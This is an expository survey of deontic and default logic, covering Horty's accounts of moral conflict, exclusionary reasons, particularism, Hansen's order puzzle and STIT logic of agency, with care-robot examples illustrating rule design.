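4. O((A ∨ B) ∧ ¬A) (from lines 2 and 3, which are consistent with each other)
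5. OB (from line 4, by weakening)

B could have been anything, so every act becomes obligatory.

The conflict account blocks this at line 4. A ∨ B is in one extension and ¬A is in another, but no extension contains both. Smith's two duties, however, belong to the same extension, so she still has to perform alternative service. Her duties have exactly the same logical form as lines 2 and 3, so no rule that looks only at the form of the obligations could allow her inference and forbid the one about Sam. Distinguishing the two inferences requires knowing which default rules the obligations came from.

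The disjunctive account blocks the argument earlier, because OA and O¬A can't both hold if there is a consistent extension. It therefore allows combining obligations without restriction.

The problem can arise even if obligations never conflict, because reasons plainly do. If reasons obeyed weakening and consistent combining, the same five lines would give you a reason to throw Sam into the canal. This counts in favour of Horty's decision to derive obligations from extensions instead of deriving reasons from other reasons.

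| | Standard deontic logic | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can OA and O¬A both hold? | no | yes | no, if an extension exists |
| Weakening | yes | yes | yes |
| Combining | always | within one extension | always |
| Duties to the twins | contradictory if you have both | save the first; save the second | save one or the other |
| Theory with no extension | doesn't arise | nothing is obligatory | everything is obligatory |

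If the facts are fixed and consistent and there is at least one extension, the disjunctive account obeys all the laws of standard deontic logic. We can treat a world as ideal if every statement in at least one extension is true there. A is then obligatory when it is true in all the ideal worlds. Horty adds an explanation of how the rules, priorities and facts determine which worlds are ideal, so the ideal worlds can change when the facts do.

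### Van Fraassen's proposal

The account of conflicting obligations goes back to Bas van Fraassen's 1973 paper *Values and the Heart's Command*. The paper mostly argues against the assumption that moral dilemmas are impossible, and only sketches a logic that would allow them. Horty (1994) connected that logic to default reasoning in *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic*.

Van Fraassen starts with a set of commands. The score of a possible world is the set of commands fulfilled in it. OA, which means that A ought to be the case, holds if some world where A is true has a score that is not a subset of the score of any world where A is false.

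The commands "save the first twin" and "save the second twin" conflict if we consider only worlds where you can't do both. You obey the first command in at least one of these worlds, and you save the first twin in every world where you obey it, so O First holds. O Second holds for the same reason. O(First ∧ Second) doesn't hold, because you don't save both twins in any of these worlds.

This is the conflict account's answer. If we turn each command "do A" into a default rule ⊤ ⇒ A with no priorities, each proper scenario is a maximal set of commands that you can obey together. For a finite set of commands, A then follows from one of these sets exactly when van Fraassen's definition makes A obligatory. His logic therefore blocks the argument about Sam in the same way.

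In the canal example, without priorities, van Fraassen's definition gives both O Lunch and O Rescue, as if Emma's lunch mattered as much as Max's life. Default logic can rank the two duties. Its rules also have premises, so a duty can depend on the circumstances.

Horty also had a practical motive for connecting deontic logic to default reasoning. Ethicists complained that deontic logic was too abstract and too far from the problems of real agents. AI researchers made similar complaints about logics of default reasoning, but *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic* argues that their field took the complaints seriously and tested some of its theories in realistic situations.

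### Obligations that depend on a condition

Horty defines a conditional obligation by adding the condition to the facts. On the conflict account, O(B/A), read as "B ought to be the case, given A", holds if B is in some extension of the enlarged theory; on the disjunctive account, it holds if B is in every extension.

Before you reach the canal, W in the lunch theory doesn't contain Drowning, so only d1 is triggered and O Lunch holds. Adding Drowning triggers d2, which defeats d1, so O(Rescue/Drowning) holds and O(Lunch/Drowning) doesn't. The new fact cancels the duty to have lunch even though the promise rule contains no explicit exception for drowning.

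The best-worlds definition of O(A/B) can also cancel duties like this, but it doesn't let us infer the duty once the condition holds. Horty's definition does, because once Drowning is in W, adding it again changes nothing, so O(Rescue/Drowning) and O Rescue are equivalent.

Under this definition, O(A/A) always holds, because adding A to the facts puts A in every extension. If Max is drowning, then he ought to be drowning. The best-worlds definition has the same defect, because Max is still drowning in the best worlds where he is drowning. Kendrick (2024) calls this the "if p, ought p" problem and proposes a solution based on default logic. A crude repair is to say that nothing is obligatory if W already entails it. This keeps the obligations to rescue Max and skip the movie. It loses a few cases of weakening, such as the duty that you rescue Max or he is drowning, but few people would want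 to keep them.

Broken promises are harder for Horty's account. In the earlier example of a promise to help a friend on Friday, let k stand for "you keep it" and a for "you apologise". Let d1 be ⊤ ⇒ k and d2 be ¬k ⇒ a, and add the fact ¬k. This fact conflicts with d1 in every scenario, so the only proper scenario is {d2}. The account yields Oa, the obligation to apologise, without the contradiction that Chisholm found in standard deontic logic. But it no longer yields Ok, the obligation to keep the promise, even though nothing excused you from keeping it.

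A program could still recover the difference by inspecting the rules. At the canal, a higher-ranked rule defeats the duty to have lunch. On Friday nothing defeats the duty to help, and d1 fails only because you didn't do what it required. The operator O doesn't record this difference, so a designer who wants a robot to recognise its own violations has to track them separately.

### Do moral dilemmas exist?

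Philosophers agree that people face terrible choices, but they disagree about whether someone can have two obligations, all things considered, that cannot both be met.

The familiar argument against dilemmas relies on the principles that obligations combine and that "ought" implies "can". If you ought to save each twin, the first principle implies that you ought to save both. But you can't save both, so the second implies that you have no such obligation. Defenders of dilemmas can reply by rejecting the unrestricted combination of obligations, as the conflict account does.

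Another argument against the conflict account doesn't depend on combining obligations. Saving the first twin rules out saving the second, so if you ought to save the first, you ought not to save the second. And if you ought not to do something, then it's false that you ought to do it. On the conflict account, the first step holds but the last doesn't. A defender can fairly object that the last step is just axiom D, which assumes that there are no dilemmas. Still, rejecting it has a real drawback, because the same rescue is then both required and forbidden.

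In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) argues against dilemmas, deriving paradoxes that he thinks rest on firmer principles than the familiar argument. He accepts that some conflicts are insoluble, but holds that your only obligation in those cases, all things considered, is to satisfy one duty or the other. The disjunctive account gives the same result for the twins, but the two theories aren't equivalent. Thomason reports that Horty built a formal model of Brink's view and found cases where it fails to yield conclusions that it should.

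In *Epistemic conflicts and the form of epistemic rules*, Knoks studies a test for beliefs on which a triggered rule is binding only if no opposing triggered rule is at least as strong. If an object looks red but equally strong testimony indicates that it's blue, the two rules cancel and you needn't believe either. That seems right for beliefs, but under the same test the two rules for rescuing the twins also cancel, so you are permitted to save neither. Horty's disjunctive account preserves the duty to save one twin because each rule is binding in one of the two scenarios.

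Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that regret is evidence of a real conflict. Someone who saves one twin may feel that they failed the other, not just that something sad happened. Default logic weakens this argument. Even on the disjunctive account, the second twin's danger triggers d2 in both extensions, so it remains a reason to save that twin. This unmet reason might explain the regret without an unmet obligation. The choice between the accounts would matter more to an accident investigator, because a robot that saves one twin has breached a duty on the conflict account but has done everything it had to on the disjunctive account.

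Horty presents the two logics as capturing different intuitions about moral conflict, and Thomason thinks both are viable. The claim that they serve both sides is mostly right, because opponents can share the same facts, rules, priorities and extensions, and disagree only about whether an obligation must follow from just one extension or from all of them. When there is only one extension, both logics give the same obligations.

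The disjunctive account inherits the problem of floating conclusions, which Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, raised against the skeptical approach to belief. "Save one of the twins" is a floating conclusion, but it seems safe, since one twin's danger casts no doubt on the other's. A floating conclusion drawn from conflicting instructions may not be. Suppose two nurses read the same chart and tell a care robot to give Ann two different drugs, which she can't take together. Under the disjunctive account, the robot must give her one drug or the other, even though the disagreement is a good reason to give her neither until somebody has checked the chart. The designer would need to add a rule for such cases.

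Both logics keep the weakening rule, so both exclude the view of the consequentialists in Nair's wedding example, who hold that the guest ought to accept-and-behave but deny that he ought to accept. Any extension that contains "he accepts and behaves" also contains "he accepts". Replacing "some extension" with "every extension" doesn't change this, so a designer who wanted to accommodate those consequentialists would have to change how obligations follow from an extension.

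## Exceptions: changing priorities and excluded reasons

So far, default rules have mostly failed because a stronger rule opposed them, but reasons can fail in other ways. In an example from *The Logic of Reasons*, Eric and Susan look at Tweety from a distance. Eric says Tweety is a bird, and Susan says Tweety isn't. If Susan is the more reliable witness, her statement defeats his in the ordinary way, by outweighing it.

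Suppose that Eric is normally the better witness, but Rachael tells you that his eyesight is poor. This reduces the weight of Eric's statement, perhaps enough for Susan's to outweigh it, but it isn't evidence about Tweety. If Rachael instead tells you that Eric can't tell birds from other objects, his statement no longer counts at all. You then have no reason to think Tweety is a bird, even if Susan says nothing.

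The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are stronger opposing reasons, from undercutting defeaters, which stop another reason from counting. A fixed ranking of rules can represent only rebutting defeaters. Horty adds one device for changes in the weight of reasons and another for reasons that stop counting.

### Reasoning about priorities

People argue about rankings as well as facts. If someone doubts that a meteorologist knows more about tomorrow's rain than a passer-by, you can give reasons to believe it, and more reasons if they doubt those.

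Horty handles this by letting statements such as d1 < d2 appear inside the theory, either as facts in W or as the conclusions of default rules. W also contains the axioms that no two rules outrank each other and that the ranking is transitive. Each scenario S then generates its own ranking, in which d2 outranks d1 if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ d1 < d2. S is proper if it passes the earlier test for proper scenarios under its own ranking.

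In a constructed case, a doctor tells the care robot to bring Ann tea and a dietitian tells it not to. A hospital policy ranks dietitians above doctors on food. A note on the ward ranks them the other way round, but hospital policies outrank ward notes.

- W = {Doctor, Dietitian}, plus the axioms
- d1: Doctor ⇒ Tea
- d2: Dietitian ⇒ ¬Tea
- d3: ⊤ ⇒ d1 < d2 (the hospital policy)
- d4: ⊤ ⇒ d2 < d1 (the ward note)
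- d5: ⊤ ⇒ d4 < d3

The scenario {d2, d3, d5} generates the ranking d1 < d2 and d4 < d3. Under that ranking, d2 defeats d1 and d3 defeats d4. Nothing opposes d5, so the scenario contains exactly the binding rules. The rival scenario {d1, d4, d5} fails because d5 still ranks the policy above the note, so d3 defeats d4. {d2, d3, d5} is therefore the only proper scenario, and Ann gets no tea. Without d5, there would be two extensions, one for each ranking.

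A reasoner can use a ranking to decide which rules to accept even when those same rules produce the ranking. It proposes a whole scenario, derives the ranking from it, and checks that the two fit together. This isn't circular, because the reasoner doesn't have to know the ranking before it starts.

One danger is that a source might raise its own rank. If the doctor adds "and my instructions outrank the dietitian's", and no other rule concerns their ranking, the doctor's instructions take priority. A designer therefore has to decide both who may give instructions about tea and who may give instructions about rank.

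A ranking also contains less information than a set of weights. In an example from *The Logic of Reasons*, Max is invited to a wedding at an inconvenient time of year. He wouldn't go to see only his aunt Olive or only his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see both. If the rule about inconvenience outranks each of the rules about the aunts, it defeats them and he stays at home. The designer can add a higher-ranked rule for when both aunts are going, but the logic doesn't connect that rule's strength to the strength of the rules for each aunt.

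Adding the reasons up automatically wouldn't be safe either. Two symptoms might each suggest a disease that drug A treats, but together suggest a third disease, for which drug A is wrong. According to *The Logic of Reasons*, there is no known successful general account of how reasons combine, so for now somebody has to write these combinations by hand.

### Excluded rules

Horty adds a predicate, Out, to represent reasons that stop counting. Out(d1) means that rule d1 is excluded, and a scenario S excludes d1 if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Out(d1). He then redefines "triggered" so that a rule is triggered only if its premise holds and the scenario doesn't exclude it. The definitions of conflict, defeat and binding stay the same.

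His example is an object that looks red to you. The theory has four rules, with d1 < d2 and d1 < d3 < d4:

- d1: LooksRed ⇒ Red
- d2: FriendDenies ⇒ ¬Red (a reliable friend says that it isn't red)
- d3: Drug ⇒ Out(d1) (you have taken a drug that makes everything look red)
- d4: Antidote ⇒ Out(d3)

| Facts | Proper scenario | Conclusion about the colour |
|---|---|---|
| LooksRed, FriendDenies | {d2} | not red |
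| LooksRed, Drug | {d3} | none |
| LooksRed, Drug, Antidote | {d1, d4} | red |

In the friend example, d1 is triggered but defeated, so the object's appearance is still a reason to think it is red. In the drug example, d1 isn't triggered, so the appearance is no reason to think anything about the colour, though the object may still be red. The antidote excludes the drug rule, so d1 counts again.

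In an implementation, the staged test for circular support has to check exclusion against the whole scenario, as it does for conflict and defeat. If it checked only the stage reached so far, it would admit d1 at the first stage, before the drug rule had excluded it.

Horty uses the same device for what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called exclusionary reasons. In Raz's example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school provides a good education, but sending him there would undermine Colin's support for public education. Colin has also promised his wife to consider only their son's interests. Raz thinks this promise is a second-order reason, a reason about which other reasons to consider, rather than one more reason for choosing the school.

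In Horty's simplified version, d1 supports the school because of the education it offers, and d2 opposes it because of its effect on public education. Colin's promise becomes a general rule excluding any rule that doesn't concern his son's welfare. It excludes d2, so the proper scenario contains d1 and the promise rule, and Colin chooses the school. If Colin's boss were a governor of the school, that would give Colin another reason to choose it, but the promise would exclude that reason too. An ordinary opposing reason couldn't remove reasons both for and against the school.

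Exclusion can also leave a theory with no extension. Suppose Eric says he is unreliable. If you trust him, you have a reason to ignore what he said, but ignoring it removes that reason. Pollock's theory gives an answer in this case, but Horty's doesn't. A faulty sensor that reports its own fault could cause the same problem. The designer can avoid it by writing separate rules for readings and fault reports, so that a fault report excludes only the readings.

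### Exclusion and weight

Several philosophers have treated an excluded reason as one whose weight has fallen to zero, and Horty once defined exclusion as falling below a threshold of priority. On any view of this kind, excluding a rule also excludes every rule ranked below it.

Horty later found a counterexample to the threshold view. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel orders the soldier to ignore the major. The colonel's order excludes the major's order but not the captain's, even though the captain's ranks lower, so the soldier should obey the captain.

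The threshold view fits other cases better. Suppose one mathematician reports a proof of a conjecture and a more reliable one reports a proof that it is false. A third, more reliable than either, says that the second is too unreliable to trust. You should then ignore the first as well. To get this result, Horty adds a statement to W that if a rule is excluded, so is every rule ranked below it. This statement would give the wrong result for the officers, so it makes sense to leave it out of the definition of exclusion and add it when needed.

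Pollock thought that a weaker rule can't exclude a stronger one. Horty's definitions allow it, and he defends this by pointing to the different standards of evidence used in law. His view has some merit, since a remark about whether Eric is reliable doesn't compete with Eric's remark about Tweety. But it is alarming in a chain of command, where a captain could cancel a major's order by telling the soldier to ignore it.

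For such cases, Horty tentatively suggests protecting the stronger rule. Let d1 be the captain's order to ignore the major and d2 be the major's order, with d1 < d2. Horty adds ¬Out(d2) to the conclusion of d2, so that the major's order also forbids its own exclusion. Under the definitions above, this makes {d2} a proper scenario but doesn't rule out {d1}, because d2 can't defeat anything once d1 has excluded it. Adding a separate rule d3: ⊤ ⇒ ¬Out(d2), with d1 < d3, solves the problem. The captain's order doesn't exclude d3, so d3 always defeats it, leaving {d2, d3} as the only proper scenario. A care robot would need rules like d3 to stop a visitor from cancelling a doctor's instruction.

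### Dancy's argument against moral principles

If reasons can disappear when the facts change, perhaps there are no moral principles for a designer to write down. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a version of this view, called particularism. Parent quotes his definition of the opposing view, generalism, which holds that moral thought depends on "a suitable supply of moral principles". Particularism denies this. Dancy's argument runs roughly as follows:

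1. A feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason for it, or even a reason against it, in another. (Philosophers call this holism about reasons.)
2. A moral principle has to state that a feature counts in the same direction in every case.
3. So, given holism, we can't expect there to be enough true moral principles to guide moral thought.
4. People nevertheless manage to make sound moral judgements.
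5. So moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of moral principles.

Dancy supports the first premise with examples. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but not if the friend stole it from a library. Parent finds further support in cases where someone breaks a duty. A duty to visit your neighbours is a reason to tell them you are coming, but not if you aren't going to go, even though you still have a duty to go.

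Dancy allows some exceptions to holism. Causing gratuitous pain to an unwilling victim may always count against an act, but he thinks this is because of what pain is, not because reasons in general must work the same way in every case.

Horty rejects the second premise. The book example needs only two rules:

- d1: Borrowed ⇒ Return (return the book to your friend)
- d2: Stolen ⇒ Out(d1)

When W contains only Borrowed, d1 is triggered and borrowing is a reason to return the book. When W also contains Stolen, d2 excludes d1 and borrowing is no longer a reason to return it. Only the facts differ between the two cases. The theory is therefore holistic about reasons, even though it consists entirely of general principles, understood as generalisations with exceptions.

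Parent represents the theft differently, with a stronger rule for returning the book to the library. On Horty's definition of a reason, borrowing would then still be a reason, though a defeated one. Dancy claims it is no reason at all, so exclusion fits his claim better. Reasons that switch to supporting the opposite conclusion are a little harder to represent. If a drug makes red things look blue and blue things look red, an exclusion rule stops the red appearance from supporting "red", but the designer needs another rule to make that appearance support "blue". The premise of that rule would have to mention both the appearance and the drug, and Dancy could object that the reason is the appearance alone.

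Horty's reply refutes the inference from holism to the rejection of principles, since a single consistent counterexample is enough. It doesn't establish that any moral principles are true, or that a manageable number of them would cover every case. A particularist could accept default logic and still predict that the list of exclusion rules will never end. An endless list is a practical worry for designers, although exclusion lets them add an exception without rewriting the old rules.

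*Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity 2018) defends an intermediate position, a weak particularism on which some features always count in the same direction and others don't. Default logic can accommodate this by protecting some rules from exclusion and not others. A protected rule could still lose to a stronger one, so its premise would always be a reason but wouldn't always settle what to do.

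### Principles with built-in exceptions

Philosophers who believe in moral principles disagree about their form. Some think principles only contribute reasons, which then have to be weighed. Others think a principle settles what you ought to do, but has a hedge, a built-in "unless" clause. In *Moral Principles*, Knoks builds a formal model of each view and compares them.

In the earlier case, you promised to have lunch with Emma, but a friend is drowning in a canal. On the contributory view, the promise and the drowning support different acts, and the drowning weighs more. On the hedged view, the principle about promises is "if you promised to have lunch, you ought to, unless somebody is drowning", so there is no conflict.

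Knoks proves that the contributory model can always be turned into a hedged one. For each rule, we find the conflicting rules that are at least as strong and add their premises to its "unless" clause. The new rules yield the same reasons and obligations. The translation also works in reverse, as long as the hedges only settle conflicts between rules. This undermines Dancy's objection that hedged principles can't explain the reasons left over after a conflict. In the hedged model, your promise to Emma is still a reason even when its hedge stops it from creating an obligation.

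A promise extracted by threats is a harder case for the contributory view, which has to treat the threat as a strong reason against keeping the promise and the promise as a weaker reason in favour. Intuitively, the promise is no reason at all. Knoks therefore models a mixed view, whose rules have both weights and hedges. Most mixed theories translate into hedged ones, except those where the same fact both outweighs and undercuts a rule. Suppose an infallible oracle tells you that a red-looking object is blue. This might outweigh the appearance and also stop it from counting, and a hedge can't show which of these happened. Knoks admits that such examples are controversial.

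These results are about very simple models, as Knoks says. In these models, only facts can trigger a rule, never the conclusion of another rule, and any two conflicting rules can be compared. Within those limits, the choice between weights and hedges is mostly about convenience. When adding a rule, a designer who uses weights has to find its place in the ranking, while a designer who uses hedges has to revisit every rule it might override.

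Knoks points out that an exclusion rule looks much like a hedge, and leaves the comparison for future work. One difference seems to be that an exclusion rule can itself be excluded, so the designer can handle the antidote by adding just one rule. With hedges, the designer has to go back to the colour rule and change "unless you took the drug" to "unless you took the drug without the antidote".

### When defeated rules come back

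Suppose one rule defeats another and is then defeated by a third. Many systems for reasoning about arguments use a principle called reinstatement, which makes a defeated argument acceptable again if everything that defeated it is itself defeated. Parent notes that Horty gave a counterexample to this principle in 2001.

An invented case about doses shows why someone might reject it:

- d1: Adult ⇒ the dose should be at least 100 mg
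- d2: Elderly ⇒ the dose should be under 50 mg
- d3: Elderly ∧ Infection ⇒ the dose should be at least 50 mg
- d1 < d2 < d3

Ann is an elderly adult with an infection, so d3 defeats d2. Reinstatement would bring back d1 and give her at least 100 mg. But d3 is evidence only that the usual dose for elderly patients is too low for her, not that she needs as much as a younger adult.

Horty's simple definition of defeat avoids this result. It allows a defeated rule to defeat others, so d2 still defeats d1 and the robot concludes only that the dose should be at least 50 mg. But this is also why Ann didn't get her blanket in the earlier example, where the manager's ban on tea defeated the nurse's order even though the ban had been overruled. The revised definition gives Ann her blanket but brings back the 100 mg dose, because d2 can no longer defeat d1 once d3 is in the scenario.

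Exclusion can handle both cases correctly. Being elderly supports a low dose and also makes the ordinary adult dose irrelevant. If we add the rule d4: Elderly ⇒ Out(d1), then d1 stays out even though d2 is defeated, and under the revised definition the robot again concludes only that the dose should be at least 50 mg. The manager's order gave no reason to ignore the nurse, so the tea case has no such rule and the robot still brings the blanket. On this diagnosis, reinstatement is sound for rules that were merely outweighed, and the apparent counterexamples leave out an exclusion. However, the logic can't detect a missing exclusion, and here the omission could at least double the patient's dose.

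### The order puzzle

The hardest case for Horty's theory involves three rules that are individually easy to follow. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, imagines that you are going to a party. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink. Your best friend asks you to do the driving. An acquaintance asks you to have a drink. Your mother's instruction matters most and the acquaintance's matters least:

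- W = {Party}
- d1: Party ⇒ Drink
- d2: Party ⇒ Drive
- d3: Drink ⇒ ¬Drive
- d1 < d2 < d3

Most people would drive and turn down the drink, but in Horty's theory the only proper scenario is {d1, d3}, so you ought to drink and let your friend down. No higher-ranked rule conflicts with drinking itself, so d1 is binding. Drinking then triggers d3, which defeats d2. The revised definition of defeat gives the same result.

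Horty has defended this result with an example of the same form. In winter, a captain orders Corporal O'Reilly to turn on the heat, a major orders him to keep the window closed, and a colonel orders him to open the window whenever the heat is on. O'Reilly will face a court martial if he disobeys an order, unless obeying it would have meant disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If he turns on the heat and opens the window, he has disobeyed only the major, and the colonel's order is his excuse.

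Hansen replies that O'Reilly needs this excuse only because he obeyed the captain. At the start, he could have kept the window closed without disobeying the colonel. A low-ranking order shouldn't make him create a situation in which he has to disobey a higher one.

Hansen's objection is more pressing for machines. Suppose a building robot's duties, from most to least important, are to unlock the doors when the fire alarm sounds, to keep them locked at night, and to test the alarm when a visitor asks. On Horty's theory, a visitor who isn't allowed to open the doors could get them opened by asking for a test.

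The puzzle also arises for beliefs. You know from physics that lightning doesn't strike people in cars. A coroner tells you that a man was struck by lightning, and a neighbour who sometimes speculates tells you that he was driving. If we turn these three claims into default rules, with physics ranked highest and the neighbour lowest, Horty's theory accepts the neighbour's story and rejects the coroner's finding. The court-martial defence doesn't apply here, because nobody has given an order.

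Hansen instead proposes going through the rules from highest-ranked to lowest, reading each as an ordinary "if". A rule is kept if it is consistent with the facts and the rules already kept. At the party, you keep your mother's rule and your friend's. The acquaintance's rule would then cause a contradiction, so you drop it, and you ought to drive. Rules of equal or unknown rank can be taken in any order that respects the ranking, so there may be more than one possible set of kept rules.

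This method also yields at least one set of rules whenever the facts are consistent. In another of Hansen's examples, your doctor tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, your friends ask you to go out without one, and your aunt, whose wish ranks lowest, wants a letter. Horty's theory has no extension here, for the same reason as in the example of the opening and closing door. On the conflict account, you therefore have no duty to write to your aunt, even though the letter is unrelated to the scarf. Hansen's method drops your friends' request and keeps the duty to write.

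Horty's theory can still give the expected answer if the designer rewrites the troublesome rule. Perhaps your mother meant "don't both drink and drive", which applies whether or not you have had a drink. With d3 replaced by ⊤ ⇒ ¬(Drink ∧ Drive), Horty's revised definition makes {d2, d3} the only proper scenario, and you drive. Hansen suggests testing whether such a rewriting is faithful by asking whether avoiding the condition would count as doing what the speaker wanted. Staying sober would satisfy your mother. But if the rule is to show your licence when the police stop you, never being stopped doesn't count as complying, so the same rewriting would not be faithful.

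## Agency in STIT logic: choices, guarantees and refraining

In a default rule such as Drowning ⇒ Rescue, "Rescue" is just a statement that is true or false. Unlike default logic, STIT logic has a special way to represent who makes that statement true and whether that agent could have done anything else.

### Outcomes instead of acts

When a man raises his arm, his arm goes up, but philosophers disagree about what the act of raising it is. STIT logic avoids this question because its basic form has no names for acts. It has only an operator, "a sees to it that", which attaches to a sentence about an outcome. For example, "the king exiled Anselm" becomes "the king sees to it that Anselm is in exile".

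EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of slides from a summer school on agent systems, presents Belnap and Perloff's principles behind this approach. A sentence describes something an agent did if we can usefully paraphrase it as "the agent sees to it that ...", and any sentence can fill the gap. For example, "Queequeg struck home with his harpoon" describes something Queequeg did, while "Queequeg's harpoon struck home" describes only what the harpoon did. Adding "Queequeg sees to it that" to the front of each makes them equivalent.

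STIT logic suits a designer who cares about results. A rule that the robot must see to it that Ben gets help doesn't need to list all the ways to help him. But the logic can't distinguish between two methods with the same result, which causes problems later.

### Moments, histories and choice cells

A STIT model starts with a tree of moments, ordered from earlier to later. The tree can branch only towards the future, so each moment has one past and may have several possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree.

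For each agent, the model divides the histories passing through a moment into choice cells, one for each action available to that agent. The cells don't overlap, and together they cover all the histories. An agent who acts confines the future to one cell, which usually still contains many histories. When Jones butters his toast, he rules out every history in which he doesn't, but leaves the rest of his day open. An agent with no choice at a moment has a single cell containing every history through that moment.

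Two histories that stay together until some later moment must be in the same cell now. A robot choosing which room to clean today can't also be choosing between two futures that don't separate until tomorrow.

Truth also needs care, because "Ben will get help" may be true on one history and false on another that passes through the same moment. STIT logic therefore evaluates a sentence at a moment on a history. We can then define two more operators:

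- **□A** ("A is settled") is true at a moment if A is true there on every history passing through it.
- **◇A** ("A is possible") is true at a moment if A is true there on at least one of those histories.

Take the moment when Ben has just fallen. The robot and the nurse can each go to him or stay where they are, and either of them can help him alone. It is about to rain whatever they do. The grid shows the four histories:

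| | Nurse goes | Nurse stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | 1: Ben gets help, rain | 2: Ben gets help, rain |
| **Robot stays** | 3: Ben gets help, rain | 4: no help, rain |

The robot's choice cells are the rows, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The nurse's are the columns, {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

### Two operators for seeing to something

The Chellas stit formula [a]A is true at a moment on a history if A is true on every history in the same choice cell. It means that agent a's present choice guarantees A, whatever anyone else does.

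Deliberative stit adds to [a]A the condition that A is false on at least one history through the moment. In symbols, [a dstit]A is [a]A ∧ ¬□A.

As before, r is the robot and H is "Ben gets help". Rain is "it rains":

| Formula | Histories where it is true |
|---|---|
| H | 1, 2, 3 |
| [r]H | 1, 2 |
| [r dstit]H | 1, 2 |
| [r]Rain | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| [r dstit]Rain | none |
| [r](H ∨ ¬H) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
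| [r dstit](H ∨ ¬H) | none |

On history 3 Ben gets help, but the robot doesn't see to it, because its choice to stay also allows history 4, where he doesn't. Rain falls on every history in every cell, so under Chellas stit the robot sees to it that it rains, and likewise that "Ben gets help or he doesn't", which is a tautology. Deliberative stit excludes both because neither could have been false.

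The word "deliberative" is a little misleading, because neither condition requires thought, intention or knowledge. A robot can deliberatively see to something by accident, as long as its choice guaranteed the result and the result might otherwise not have occurred.

In deliberative stit, seeing to a conjunction doesn't imply seeing to each part. The robot on history 1 deliberatively sees to it that Ben gets help and it rains, because that combination fails on history 4, but it doesn't deliberatively see to it that it rains. The implication does hold for Chellas stit, which makes that operator easier to calculate with, and logicians often take it as basic and define deliberative stit from it.

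Belnap and Perloff's original operator, the achievement stit, traces a result back to an earlier choice that guaranteed it. Franz von Kutschera and Horty independently arrived at the deliberative version, which concerns the choice being made now. *The deliberative stit*, by Horty and Belnap (1995), compares it with the older operators. The deliberative version is simpler because it doesn't require a clock that matches up times on different histories.

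### Refraining and being able

The robot never sees to it that it rains, but it would be odd to praise it for refraining. Refraining has to mean more than not doing. The course notes *Session 9* give two definitions:

1. The agent doesn't see to it that A, but could: ¬[a dstit]A ∧ ◇[a dstit]A.
2. The agent sees to it that it doesn't see to it that A: [a dstit]¬[a dstit]A.

The first treats refraining as not using an opportunity, while the second treats it as something the agent does. The two are equivalent. Whether a sees to it that A depends only on which cell a chooses, so if a isn't seeing to it that A on one history, it isn't on any other history in the same cell. Its choice therefore guarantees ¬[a dstit]A. If a could have seen to it that A by choosing another cell, then ¬[a dstit]A could have been false, and both conditions for deliberative stit are met. Conversely, if a deliberatively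 sees to it that it isn't seeing to it that A, then it isn't seeing to it that A, but could have been.

On histories 3 and 4 in the grid, the robot refrains from seeing to it that Ben gets help. The nurse helps him on history 3, so the robot's refraining causes no harm there, but the robot makes the same choice on both histories.

Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, note that refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it, which is convenient for analysing prohibitions. In *The Three Musketeers*, d'Artagnan's father tells him never to sell his old yellow horse. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, read this as an instruction to refrain from selling the horse, so the prohibition is also an instruction to do something.

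An agent is able to see to it that A if ◇[a dstit]A is true, meaning that at least one available choice would guarantee A and A isn't already settled. An agent can therefore see to something exactly when it can also refrain from it. The robot may be able to refrain from helping Ben, but that doesn't mean it can ensure that he gets no help, because the nurse might still go if the robot stays put.

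This is a demanding kind of ability. An expert darts player can hit the bullseye in the everyday sense, even though she sometimes misses. If no throw guarantees a hit, she lacks the ability in the STIT sense, just as a beginner does. Herzig and colleagues think nobody has yet formalised the everyday sense satisfactorily. Belnap and Perloff accept that people seldom guarantee the results they care about, and suggest putting the uncertainty into the outcome, so that the player sees to it that a hit is highly probable. A robot's grip or wheels can fail too, so its designers would need something similar.

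### The independence of agents

STIT logic also assumes the independence of agents who choose at the same moment. This means that if we pick any one available choice for each agent, at least one history belongs to all of those choices. Belnap and Perloff picture this as a grid in which one agent picks the row and the other picks the column. With three rows and four columns, each of the twelve squares must contain at least one history.

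If one agent can guarantee an outcome, another therefore can't guarantee its opposite at the same moment. If the robot could guarantee that the door opens and the nurse could guarantee that it stays shut, the door would have to both open and stay shut in the square where they both do so.

A stranger consequence is that a can never deliberatively see to it that b deliberatively sees to it that A, when a and b are different agents. The proof needs only the definitions:

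1. Suppose that a does so on some history h. Then every history in a's present cell is one where b's choice guarantees A.
2. Take any other history k through the same moment, and look at b's cell containing k.
3. By independence, some history j lies both in a's present cell and in that cell of b's.
4. Since j is in a's cell, b's choice on j guarantees A. Since k is in the same cell of b's as j, A is true on k.
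5. But k could have been any history, so A is settled. Then b can't deliberatively see to it, which contradicts the assumption.

The grid makes this easy to see. Whether the nurse sees to something depends on the column, and the robot's row crosses every column.

Letting b choose later doesn't help either. For b to deliberatively see to it that A, A must still be able to fail when b chooses. So there is a history on which A fails and b doesn't see to it. When a chose, that history had not yet branched off from those on which b does see to it, so a's choice can't have excluded it.

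Chellas complained that it would be "bizarre" to deny that one agent can see to it that another sees to something. Belnap and Perloff agree that people say such things all the time, but argue that they mean something else. They take their examples from *The Three Musketeers*:

- Queen Anne tells d'Artagnan to fetch her diamonds, and he does. Her order guaranteed only that he was obliged to fetch them.
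- Cardinal Richelieu gets Bonacieux to agree to spy on his wife. What the Cardinal guaranteed was that Bonacieux would either agree or go back to his cell.
- Kitty gets d'Artagnan to seduce her. She guaranteed only that he probably would.

The first two readings seem right, and useful for machines. Someone who gives a robot an order creates a duty, and the robot may still fail to perform it. The forced choice works because the Cardinal acts first and Bonacieux chooses afterwards. Prevention also works over time, since a kidnapper can see to it that his victim doesn't keep an appointment.

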